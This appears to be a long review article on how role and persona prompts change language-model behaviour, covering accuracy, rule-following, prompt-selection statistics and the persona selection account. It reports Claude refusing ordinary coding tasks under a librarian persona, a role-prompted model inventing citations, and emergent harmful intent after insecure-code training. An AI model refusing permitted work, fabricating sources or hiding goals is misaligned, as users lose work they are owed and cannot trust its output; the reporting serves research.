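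Answer length matters more to the gains. In the Qwen models, where roles lengthened answers most, the average gain in depth was 0.97 points, but it was 0.46 among pairs of answers of similar length. The gain also depends on the judge. Ji and colleagues had four models score the same 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model. The gain in depth was 0.35 when scored by the original judge, which was that same Qwen model, and 0.05 when scored by Claude Opus 4.8. The judges' scores were closer on the completeness of plans, code and documents, where roles brought gains between 0.49 and 0.63. The loss in rule-following doesn't depend on a judge, because a program checks the rules.

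Roles can also lead a model to invent details. When a user asked for a detailed medical case study with references to images, the model without a role refused, partly because the images did not exist. As a "Medical Researcher" it wrote the case study and, over the following turns, supplied a journal article by "Smith, J. A., & Doe, R. L." and the signature of a chief of orthotic engineering. With the role, its depth score rose from 1.0 to 5.0, while its score for avoiding unsupported specifics fell from 5.0 to 2.6. Cases this extreme were unusual. On average, the score for avoiding unsupported specifics barely changed, and in the Qwen models its small decline disappeared after adjustment for length, because longer answers contain more statements that could lack support.

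Claude Sonnet 4.6 departs from the general pattern. It lost the least in rule-following, 17 points, but gained no depth. Its completeness score fell from 4.05 to 3.82. Its correctness score also fell, although judges disagreed on the direction of changes in correctness. Without a role, Claude's depth score was almost the same as that of Gemini 3 Flash, which improved by half a point, so a ceiling can't explain why Claude's didn't rise. Ji and colleagues offer no explanation.

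### Style, safety and recall

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, describe a similar trade-off and propose a cause. They suggest that roles help with what a model learns in post-training, such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests, but hurt what it learns in pretraining, such as facts. They think a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. They tested six small models with twelve roles, each written at three lengths from about 5 to 150 tokens.

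The clearest gain was in safety. On JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to trick models into harmful replies, a "safety monitor" role raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals across 79 prompts. The full role text includes an instruction to maintain "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content". The bare sentence "You are a safety monitor." produced about half the gain. All three safety tests contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

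The gain was not universal. Matching roles left Mistral-7B's refusal rate on JailbreakBench unchanged at 68.4%. Two models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 refused almost nothing with or without a role. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the imitation training had erased the models' earlier safety training, leaving nothing for the role to strengthen.

The evidence on style is weaker. It comes from MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10 in eight categories with only ten questions each. Matching expert roles raised Qwen2.5-7B's score in five categories, including science and writing, but lowered it in mathematics, coding and the humanities, and the average fell from 7.56 to 7.53. The roles lowered Mistral-7B's score in all eight categories and its average from 8.74 to 7.16, which is evidence against a general benefit to style.

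The loss in recall was measured on MMLU, where accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest roles and 66.3% with the longest. With 14,042 questions, a difference that large is not due to chance. The scoring method is a bigger concern, because it gave Gemma-2 misleadingly low scores on ARC-Challenge under some templates. Hu and colleagues used this method, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, to measure knowledge separately from the ability to follow a format.

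Their results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest a similar failure. Its accuracy fell by 22 points overall. With the role of a helpful assistant, its accuracy on the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The same role lowered accuracy on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects by only about six points. A model that had trouble recalling facts should still score about 25% or higher, so at least part of the drop probably comes from how accuracy was measured.

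### Why the headlines conflict

An expert role can make an answer deeper but less clear, without making it more correct. A study of such answers will report an improvement if it measures only depth, a decline if it measures only clarity, and no effect if it measures only correctness.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an average can hide changes in individual qualities. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions, either without a role or with one of 38 expert roles, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. With the best method of choosing a role, expertise depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, but the average of the six scores only moved from 4.39 to 4.38.

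The kind of question mattered too. Roles slightly raised the average for requests for advice, such as whether to worry about three days of chest pain, from 4.38 to 4.40. They lowered it from 4.44 to 4.32 for requests for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation. Whether a researcher would recommend role prompts would therefore depend on the mix of questions they had collected.

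Other conflicts between studies stem from how answers are scored. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining expert roles with step-by-step reasoning improved results by up to 44 percentage points across 20 models. This appears to directly contradict the Wharton study. Gemma3-12b gained 44 points on AQuA-RAT, a set of five-option algebra problems, scoring 23% when told to think step by step and 67% when also given an expert role.

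Guessing would score 20%, so Gemma3-12b's score without a role implies that it could do almost no algebra. Yet it got more than 85% of school mathematics problems right under the same prompt. Its accuracy on elementary science questions was 85% without any special instruction and 33% when told to think step by step, which is just as implausible a measure of its knowledge. Khan and colleagues' program searched each reply for the first thing that resembled an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. A model that discussed option A before correctly choosing option D could therefore be marked wrong, and a role that led it to state its choice more directly would appear to improve its algebra.

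The larger OpenAI models, whose baselines look normal, showed much smaller and less consistent effects. Compared with no special instruction, the researchers' chosen role raised GPT-4.1's score by 2.4 points on the algebra problems and lowered it by about one point on school mathematics.

The effect of a role can also depend on how it is turned into action. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, had models play a board game of world conquest in 50 different roles. Before each game, the model set numerical priorities, such as how strongly to favour attacks on the leading player. When it chose the numbers directly, they differed little between roles. When it instead answered a personality questionnaire in its role, and a formula converted the answers into priorities, the priorities differed more between roles, and models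 in strategically minded roles played better. If the study had tested only the direct method, it might have concluded that roles change a model's language without affecting its play.

### What remains unpredictable once the outcome is fixed

If every study measured only accuracy on multiple-choice questions and scored it properly, the average effect of an expert role would be fairly easy to predict for most models, because it is close to zero. The exceptions would still be hard to predict. For example, a developer could not have told in advance that expert roles would improve Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro but not Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

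Effects on individual questions are even harder to explain. Basil and colleagues found that a role could greatly raise or lower performance on a single question, but that these changes mostly cancelled out over a whole test, much as the effects of rewording do.

Zheng and colleagues tried to use the variation to improve accuracy. They first worked out how well a model would do if someone always picked the best of the 162 roles for each question, and accuracy rose substantially. Picking roles with hindsight would give a similar gain even if there weren't a right role for every question, so the gain doesn't show that there is one. If each role had a 1% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one, independently of the others, at least one of the 162 would succeed about 80% of the time.

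Zheng and colleagues tried to choose good roles in advance by picking the role most similar in meaning to the question, picking the best role from the right field, or training a small language model to predict which roles would work. Most of these methods barely improved on picking a role at random, and they did worse than random on the largest Qwen model. No simple property of the prompt explained which roles did well. The correlation between accuracy and the prompt's similarity to the question was 0.39 for Qwen2.5-7B and −0.02 for Qwen2.5-72B.

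Some of the variation is systematic. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert roles helped or did no harm on history questions in all nine models, but hurt or did not help in physics and engineering. The researchers don't explain the difference, and patterns like this need to be tested on new models and wordings before anyone can rely on them.

The effects of roles are also hard to predict when the outcome is depth or rule-following rather than accuracy. In Ji and colleagues' study, roles reduced rule-following in every model, which is one of the most consistent role effects measured so far. Yet a developer could not have predicted from the other seven models that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would follow rules less well without gaining any depth. Basil and colleagues still recommend trying several prompts for a specific use, since the best one may differ from case to case. However, the more prompts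 a developer tries, the more likely it is that the best result is due to chance.

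## Telling a real role effect from chance, and whether it carries over

A developer who tries twenty role prompts and keeps the best will usually see an improvement, even if none of the roles does anything. Suppose all twenty have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer tests each on its own set of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winning prompt will look about 8.6 points better than it is, an overestimate statisticians call the winner's curse. The developer will report nearly 79% and may try to explain why that role suits the task, though the gain came from chance.

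Most people test every prompt on the same questions, which makes the overstatement smaller. An easy set of questions raises all twenty scores together, so luck can separate two equally good prompts only on questions where one leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. If q is the share of such questions and n is the number of questions, the noise peculiar to each prompt has a standard deviation of √(q / 2n). With 100 shared questions, the best of twenty equally good prompts will look better than it is by these amounts:

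| Share of questions on which two prompts disagree | Average overstatement of the best of 20 |
|---|---|
| 42% | 8.6 points |
| 20% | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 4.2 points |
| 2% | 1.9 points |

The top row matches the result for separate questions, because two prompts with unrelated errors would disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of questions. Rewordings of one prompt disagree much less often. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), rewriting a prompt changed whether the answer was right on roughly 3% to 20% of questions.

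If the prompts differ in true accuracy, part of the best prompt's lead is real. Hu and Tang show that the real fraction is s² / (s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and e is the standard deviation of the noise specific to each prompt. At 10% disagreement, e is 2.2 points. If s is also 2.2 points, the best of twenty prompts will appear 5.9 points better than the average prompt, and half of that lead will disappear on new questions.

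Automatic prompt optimisers suffer from the same problem, since they write many prompts and keep those that score well. Hu and Tang ran one called GEPA, in which a language model reads the failures of a prompt and proposes a rewrite. GEPA chose between prompts for a small Qwen model on the basis of just 16 questions, and the researchers then scored its choice on 600 others:

| Task | Gain on the 16 questions | Gain on 600 fresh questions |
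|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank customers' requests | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School mathematics | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

When GEPA started from its own best prompt, the reported gain was a further 25 points on each of the two sorting tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 questions for choosing prompts, the reported and real gains differed by only about two points.

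Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a new prompt, such as a significance test, in simpler optimising loops, but the rules did not improve the final results. It worked better to keep 64 questions out of the selection and score only the starting and final prompts on them. This removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still typically off by about six points. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) likewise recommends choosing a prompt on one set of data and reporting its accuracy on another.

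### The Star Trek prompt

A prompt in the style of *Star Trek* seemed to make a language model better at school mathematics in Battle and Gollapudi's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024). They first wrote 60 system messages by hand, combining phrases such as "You are an expert mathematician" and "This will be fun!", and tested them on Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2 with up to 100 problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Then they had each model improve its own prompt with an automatic optimiser.

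The highest-scoring result came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its system message addressed a starship's command and asked it to "plot a course through this turbulence and locate the source of the anomaly". The model was to begin its answer with a captain's log entry. Battle and Gollapudi remarked that the model's mathematical reasoning apparently "can be enhanced by the expression of an affinity for Star Trek".

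Their own figures make it doubtful that the prompt helped at all. These are its results on two sets of 50 questions, next to those of the best hand-written message:

| Prompt | Questions used by the optimiser | Evaluation questions |
|---|---|---|
| Star Trek | 66% | 52% |
| Best of the 60 hand-written messages | 44% | 68% |
| No system message | not reported | 60% |

Each prompt did better on the questions used to select it. On the evaluation questions, which the optimiser had not used, the model got four fewer right with the Star Trek prompt than with no system message. A difference of four questions out of 50 could easily be chance, so it doesn't prove that the prompt did harm. With 100 evaluation questions, the three models scored 39%, 46% and 60% with their optimised prompts, and 35%, 47% and 63% without a system message.

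Battle and Gollapudi compared hand-written and optimised prompts by averaging each prompt's scores on both sets of questions, and the optimised prompts usually scored higher. But each average includes a score that selection had inflated. The best hand-written prompts did worse on the optimiser's questions in every comparison, once by 31 points, which suggests that those questions were harder. If so, the optimised prompts' lead on them may be partly real.

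Even if the gain were real, its cause would still be unclear. The researchers did not remove the space travel and keep the rest, try another adventure story of the same length, or test the system message and the captain's log separately. The log entry alone could have changed how the model set out its answer. An optimiser searches for prompts with high scores but does not test which part of a prompt produced them.

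### Isolating the role

A role prompt such as "you are a cardiologist" puts extra text in front of the question, in one particular wording. A model may respond to the extra text or the wording rather than to the role, so a test of the role has to control for both. A researcher can write several versions of the role and several neutral passages of the same length, put them all in the same position, and test each one repeatedly on questions that were not used to choose the wording.

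Suppose five versions of the role score 74%, 71%, 73%, 70% and 72%, five neutral passages score 71%, 70%, 72%, 69% and 73%, and the bare question scores 68%. The best role scores six points higher than the bare question, but at most one of those points comes from the role. The neutral passages average 71%, so three points come from adding any text. The roles average 72%, only one point more, and the other two points come from picking the best wording.

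Repeating each question averages out random variation in the answers, but the questions themselves may happen to suit the role. Asking 100 questions 25 times each still tests only 100 questions. If switching from the neutral text to the role changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.1 / n) for n questions, which is 3.2 percentage points for 100 questions and one point for 1,000. A reliable test for a two-point effect therefore needs a thousand questions or more.

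Neutral text can change a model's answers. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, had ten models choose between pairs of options, such as a memorable rounded figure or an exact but awkward one for a headline. They compared sets of choices on a scale where 1 means identical. When a model answered again under the same generic prompt, the match with its earlier choices averaged 0.979. When it first read a 500-word description it had written of itself, the match fell to 0.918. Unrelated prose of about the same length, on subjects such as ocean currents, moved the answers only modestly less, which suggests that what the description said does not explain the whole fall. Babu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the unrelated prose in three lengths, to match the self-descriptions, and in two styles, in case the mood of a single passage affected the result.

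The share of the effect that neutral text accounts for varies a lot. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 act as a financial agent with an assigned persona and repeated a text at every step of the simulation. Repeating regulatory boilerplate had a small but detectable effect (p = 0.041), while repeating the persona's own instructions, at the same length and position, had an effect about ten times as large.

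*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) measured how far a Llama model took on the beliefs of a historical character's time when given different sets of facts. The effect was 0.88 with biographical facts about that character, 0.67 with facts about other characters, and about 0.35 with neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica. So part of the effect appeared without any biography, and a further part required a biography but not one that matched the character.

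### The librarian who was meant to be neutral

Neutral texts can be hard to identify in advance. Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks. The system prompt contained either no persona or a biography several paragraphs long. Two of the biographies described software engineers. The third, a control of similar length with no engineering content, described Linnea, a research librarian. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, and ran every combination five times, for 480 replies in all.

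As Linnea, Claude included a disclaimer in 55 of its 60 replies, such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer." Its programs passed 67% of the tests, down from 92% without a persona. Nearly three quarters of that drop came from the 12 replies that contained no code and so scored zero. GPT-5.5 gave no disclaimers and never declined, and its score fell only from 97% to 95%. Linnea's biography doesn't mention programming or turning down requests, so Claude must have inferred that behaviour from the rest of the description.

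Salomon and colleagues' preregistered analysis found a clear difference between the two models in how personas affected correctness (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), but it assumed that a persona has the same effect on every task. When they allowed for having only twelve tasks, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.12). The disclaimers are firmer evidence because they appeared in most of Claude's replies on all twelve tasks, although the researchers decided how to count disclaimers and refusals only after seeing them. The study also tested only one librarian persona, Linnea, in one wording, and Claude might have written the code if given a different librarian persona.

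A role can contain an implied instruction. When Claude was given the role of Ron, one of the engineers, who likes minimal code, its replies were 30% shorter. Salomon and colleagues point out that Claude may just have been following a sentence in Ron's biography, which says his code is usually shorter than his teammates'. They propose testing that sentence and the rest of the biography separately.

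### Sixteen players and no neutral prefix

In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, Nakajima (2026) had GPT-4.1 play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Some games began with one of sixteen persona sentences, each giving a name, age, occupation and traits such as patience or impulsiveness.

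In one version, Nakajima kept the payoffs but swapped the labels, so that the action called "Cooperate" had the higher payoff. Without a persona, GPT-4.1 chose "Defect", the action with the lower payoff, in all 40 decisions. With any of the sixteen personas, it chose "Cooperate" instead.

Any sentence in the persona's position, even one about the weather, might have broken the model's habit of answering "Defect", so the result doesn't show that a persona made the model think about the game. A neutral prefix of the same length, punctuation and position would have tested this, but Nakajima says that the study did not include one. Even with that test, the personas could have made the model respond to either the friendlier word or the action with the higher payoff, because "Cooperate" was both.

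The missing control matters much less when personas are compared with each other. In the repeated games, the eight personas with mostly cooperative traits cooperated 51 to 72 percentage points more often in the first round than the other eight. All sixteen had a sentence in the same place, so extra text alone can't explain the gap. The content of the sentences must matter, although names, ages and occupations varied along with the traits.

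The winner's curse came up here too. One persona seemed to respond to the chance that the game would continue, cooperating 33% of the time when another round was unlikely and 75% when it was likely. However, outside reviewers noticed that this persona had been selected from 32 combinations of persona and wording without correcting for the number of tries. When Nakajima reanalysed the data, two corrections gave p-values of 0.059 and 0.043, and under a stricter one the persona did not qualify for the test. Each figure is based on only six games, and Nakajima now treats the result as something to replicate.

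Changing the description of the game had as large an effect as any persona. The original prompt for GPT-4.1 gave the chance that "the session continues with another round". Nakajima changed this to the chance that it "goes on for one more round" and moved the sentence. Without any persona, first-round cooperation rose from 0 to 37 of 40 decisions. The experiment can't separate the effect of the new wording from that of the new position. In single-round games, rewording had almost no average effect, so a prompt that is stable in one setting may not be in another. Several wording and label effects reversed on a Gemini model, although that model may have changed during the study.

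### When a new phrasing makes a different role

Whether a role effect survives rewording depends on what counts as the same role. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers that had language models speak for demographic groups, and found that researchers wrote the personas in very different ways. Some prompts stated the persona directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some described it in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and others used an interview in which the persona had already answered questions about their background. The prompts also differed in whether they named the group outright, listed it as a category ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only implied it with a name such as Ms. Hernandez.

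Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations, each in two phrasings, on five open models. One task was to write a self-description. All the prompts were in English, but models sometimes answered in another language, almost only for Hispanic personas. These are the percentages of non-English answers for Hispanic personas when the prompt named the group outright:

| Format | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
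|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 36.5% | 8.3% |
| Third person | 69.5% | 2.8% |
| Interview | 0.0% | 12.6% |

Tests on Gemma alone would support using interviews to prevent non-English answers, but on the smaller Llama model the interview format did worst of the three. With names, neither model gave any non-English answers in any format. Interviews and names also reduced stereotyped vocabulary in all five models, so some of the advice carries over.

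Comparing the two phrasings of each prompt helps separate the effect of format from that of ordinary rewording. Lutz and colleagues measured how unequally the stereotyped words were distributed across the groups. Switching from a direct statement to an interview reduced this inequality significantly in every model, while switching between the two phrasings made little difference. A persona's effect can therefore stay much the same when the prompt is paraphrased, yet change a good deal when the prompt introduces the persona in another way.

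Replacing a description with a name may also change the person being portrayed. In the study, some surnames common among Black Americans led to personas who lived in France, including a history enthusiast from Paris called Mr. Jeanbaptiste. A researcher who replaced "a Black man" with that name would have changed the role as well as the wording.

### Predictable without being portable

Suppose a role effect has survived all these checks on one model. A developer will want to know whether it holds for new questions, after a rewrite, and on the next model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested this with questions that had two possible answers, A and B. They read the probability of each answer from the model and calculated the log odds:

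z = log p(A) − log p(B)

They defined the effect of a persona attribute as the change in z when only that attribute changes in the prompt and everything else stays the same. For example, if a risk-taking persona gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%, z is log 4, or 1.39. If a cautious persona gives each 50%, z is 0. The effect is 1.39, so the risk-taking persona makes the odds of A four times as high.

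This method avoids two of the problems above. Reading the probabilities directly removes sampling noise. Both prompts contain a persona sentence in the same place, so each serves as a control for the other.

The researchers measured 57 attributes in this way, from age and country to sleep quality and leisure interests, using statements such as "You accept moderate risk." They used seven pairs of open models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Tülu families, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and a post-trained version of it.

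They then tried to predict the effects in the post-trained model from those in the base model. The simplest rule multiplies every effect by the same number. A more detailed rule has a separate multiplier, which they call a gain, for each attribute and each of three kinds of question (opinions, decisions and social judgements), or 171 gains in all. They fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. Apart from some weights that balance the categories, the score was:

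Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

Here y is the measured effect and ŷ is the predicted effect. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a rule that predicts no effect scores 0.

The single multiplier achieved a Q² between 0.62 and 0.79 on the new questions, depending on the pair. The base model can therefore be used to predict much of an attribute's effect on a post-trained model's answers, even on questions nobody has tried. Separate gains raised Q² by 0.031 for OLMo-3 and 0.013 for Qwen2.5. For the other five pairs, the improvement was not significant under the strictest analysis. Even in OLMo-3 the improvement was modest, reducing the typical error from 1.05 to 1.01 in log odds. It reflected a real pattern, though, in which post-training strengthened most effects in OLMo-3 but weakened the effect of gender for all three kinds of question.

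Zhou and colleagues then used the gains from one pair to predict the effects in another, across 42 combinations. They scaled the overall strength of the gains to suit the new pair. In 40 combinations, the predictions were worse than those from the new pair's single multiplier alone, and in 29 of these the difference was significant. A more flexible adjustment, which could weaken or ignore the pattern from the first pair, removed the significant losses but produced no significant improvements. The median improvement was 0.03 points.

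Measurements on one model, with one style of prompt, help predict that model's answers to new questions, but the detailed pattern does not help with another model. This is what they mean by effects that are "predictable without being portable". The clearest case is OLMo-3, whose own gains added 3.1 points, while gains borrowed from the other six pairs added 0.19 on average, even with the flexible adjustment. For most of the other models, the failure is weaker evidence against portability, because their own gains hardly improved on the single multiplier, leaving little for a borrowed pattern to capture.

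The models still have something in common. When the researchers predicted one post-trained model's effects directly from another's, without using the base models and with a single adjustment for strength, the median Q² was 0.47. A developer who moves to a new model can expect many attributes to shift the answers in roughly the same ways as before, but would predict the effects less well from the old model than from the new model's own base version.

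Rewording the prompts also made the old gains less accurate within a single model. The original prompts began with "Persona:" and usually addressed the model as "you", while the reworded ones began with "Profile of the respondent:" and described the persona in the third person. In all six pairs tested, gains refitted to the new wording predicted better than the old gains with their strength adjusted, by between 0.8 and 3.9 points. In three pairs, the old gains did significantly worse than a single multiplier. An ordinary paraphrase might do less damage, since this one also changed the perspective. Changing only the solved examples in the prompt was less damaging, and the old gains remained useful in four of the six pairs.

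The old and new gains had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 by one common measure, mainly because all the gains shared a similar average. Suppose the old gains for two attributes are 1.1 and 0.9, and the new ones are 0.9 and 1.1. Without subtracting the average, their correlation is 0.98, but the old gains rank the attributes in the wrong order, and using them to predict the new gains gives about four times the squared error of assuming that both are 1. When the researchers subtracted the average in their own data, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

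These results come from small models choosing between two letters, on questions written for the study, so they may not apply to larger models or long answers. Effects measured by testing a role one sentence at a time also may not carry over to longer descriptions. In another of the study's experiments, Zhou and colleagues put a single trait into a full personal profile, where it had only 2% to 10% of the effect on the base models that it had on its own. The longer text may dilute the trait, or other details may matter more, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

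Measuring again is safest after the prompt changes, but it takes a lot of data. With 64 questions per attribute, gains updated on the new prompt usually did better than gains carried over from another prompt, but this required about 36,700 prompts for each pair of models.

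## Explaining a role as the choice of a character

Zhou and colleagues could predict much of a persona's effect on a post-trained model from its effect on the base model, so roles seem to draw on something that models learn in pretraining. The most developed account of what they learn uses terms from psychology. In this account, a model learns to imitate many characters because predicting human text requires predicting what many different people would write. Post-training then makes one character, a helpful assistant, the default, and a role prompt works by changing which character the model imitates.

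### Simulators and improvisers

The idea took shape when people mostly worked with base models. A writer known as Janus developed it in *Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture. GPT-3 would produce arguments for a policy under one prompt and against it under the next, which didn't fit researchers' long-held picture of advanced AI as an agent with its own goal. Janus compared the network to the laws of physics, which govern a moving person and a falling rock alike. In this comparison, the network provides a rule for continuing text from the starting conditions set by the prompt. Janus called the network a simulator and the characters that appear in its text simulacra.

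Janus argued that a better predictor can still predict weak performers. Predicting a beginner well means predicting the beginner's mistakes, so a base model may get a question wrong that it could have got right, because the text so far reads like the work of someone who would get it wrong. An expert role might remove this cause of error.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compared a chatbot to an improvising actor who hasn't settled on a part. They illustrated this with twenty questions, a game in which a person asks the chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so it can't have settled on one at the start. Shanahan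 and colleagues think the conversation so far likewise rules out some characters and leaves many others possible.

They were writing about base models, and they took no position on whether anything inside the network corresponds to the characters. They also pointed out that a chatbot could commit to an object by writing it down where the player can't see it. A model that reasons before it answers can do this.

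### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic applied the idea to modern assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. They don't claim the idea as their own, and their main contribution is to name it and collect the evidence.

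Much of that evidence comes from surprising effects of training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, this didn't happen. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but it suggested a different kind of author, a saboteur in one and someone following instructions in the other.

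Another experiment comes closer to a role prompt. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", with no examples of German answers. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. This is a rare case where the cause of a role prompt's effect is known, because the researchers had put the link between the name and the behaviour into the training data.

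Marks and colleagues also point to human habits that probably nobody trained into models on purpose. For example, when asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Interpretability research has also found persona vectors and the Assistant Axis, which are directions in activation space that seem to represent both the Assistant and characters from pretraining.

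Later studies support this explanation. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on stories about pairs of characters with opposite habits. The assistant took on the habits of the character that resembled it more, and the result extended to other personas set up in a system prompt. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to remove an impolite persona from a Llama model. One standard method made the model reproduce much less of its earlier impolite answers, but the model wrote new ones when told to be impolite, so the persona was a general way of answering rather than a set of stored answers.

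Most of this evidence is about training, though, and a role prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Even if the Assistant is a character, "You are a cardiologist" could either replace the Assistant with a cardiologist or have the Assistant play one, as an actor would. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility of one persona playing another but don't settle how often it happens.

Researchers also leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme is the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, the network has no goals of its own and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. In between, post-training might have added a simple mechanism, called a router, that switches between characters.

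Their observations don't fit either extreme well. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a base model would. In another test, a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task that Claude tended to prefer if a coin came up heads and one that it tended to avoid if the coin came up tails. The message broke off before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was completing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Over many variants of the test, the base model usually split close to evenly between heads and tails.

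The account is also hard to refute. Human-like behaviour supports it. When a model wrongly gives 9.11 as greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a competent assistant but lacked the ability. That may be right, but this kind of explanation leaves few wrong answers that could count against the account.

An example in their appendix shows that an answer can fail to reveal which character is behind it. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to imitate Alice, who knows what happened and lies, or it could switch to Bob, who gives the same answer truthfully because his knowledge stops in 2020.

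### Writing the account as a mixture

Researchers who want to test the account write it as a weighted average, or mixture:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(answer | character, prompt)

The sum runs over all the characters the model can imitate. In each term, the first factor is the character's weight, the probability that this character is speaking, given the prompt. The second factor is the probability that this character would give the answer.

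In an invented case with only two characters, a careful specialist gets 80% of medical questions right, and a confident performer who sounds like an expert gets 60% right.

| Prompt | Weight of specialist | Weight of performer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 50% | 50% | 40% + 30% = 70% |
| A role that favours the specialist | 70% | 30% | 56% + 18% = 74% |
| A role that favours the performer | 30% | 70% | 24% + 42% = 66% |

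Suppose a developer adds "You are a world-renowned cardiologist". A supporter of the account can explain a rise in accuracy to 74% by saying that the role gave more weight to the specialist, and a fall to 66% by saying that it gave more weight to the performer. The formula fits both results because the only evidence for the weights is the accuracy they are meant to explain. Basil and colleagues found a gain in Gemini 2.0 Flash but not in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and describing this as a difference in weights would add nothing to the finding.

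The formula rules out an accuracy of 85% here only if each character's accuracy is the same under every prompt and there is no third character.

A real test would estimate the weights from something other than the accuracy. Suppose that, on a separate set of questions, the specialist admits uncertainty in 90% of answers and the performer in 30%. If the model admits uncertainty in 72% of answers under the role prompt, the specialist's weight must be 70%, because 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%. The researcher can then predict an accuracy of 74% before marking any medical answers, and a result of 66% would count against the account. The researcher would also have to measure the two characters' own rates in advance, perhaps with prompts that leave little doubt about which character is speaking. Otherwise the researcher could also adjust the 80% and the 60% afterwards to fit the result.

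The characters' weights also shift as the model writes, since each sentence is evidence of who is speaking. If the specialist opens with "It depends" 40% of the time and the performer 10% of the time, opening this way raises the specialist's weight from 50% to 80%. A chance difference in the first few words could then determine which character writes the rest.

### Attempts to measure the weights

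Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) came closest to such a prediction in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of how a certain type of person, such as a narcissist, would answer yes-or-no questions. They then measured how likely the model was to answer new questions as that person would.

In their formula, each example multiplies the odds that the character is speaking. Suppose the probability of a character starts at 1%, and each example is twice as likely to come from that character as from anyone else. The probability is then 7% after three examples, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. The model's answers followed a similar S-shaped curve, except that each example multiplied the odds by less than the one before.

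Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the model towards or away from each personality by adding a vector to its activations, which shifted the curve. When they fitted the formula to some strengths of this push, its predictions at other strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers across five personalities. But they inferred the weights from the same kind of yes-or-no answers that they were predicting. They also used lists of examples, which give the model much more evidence about a character than a role sentence does.

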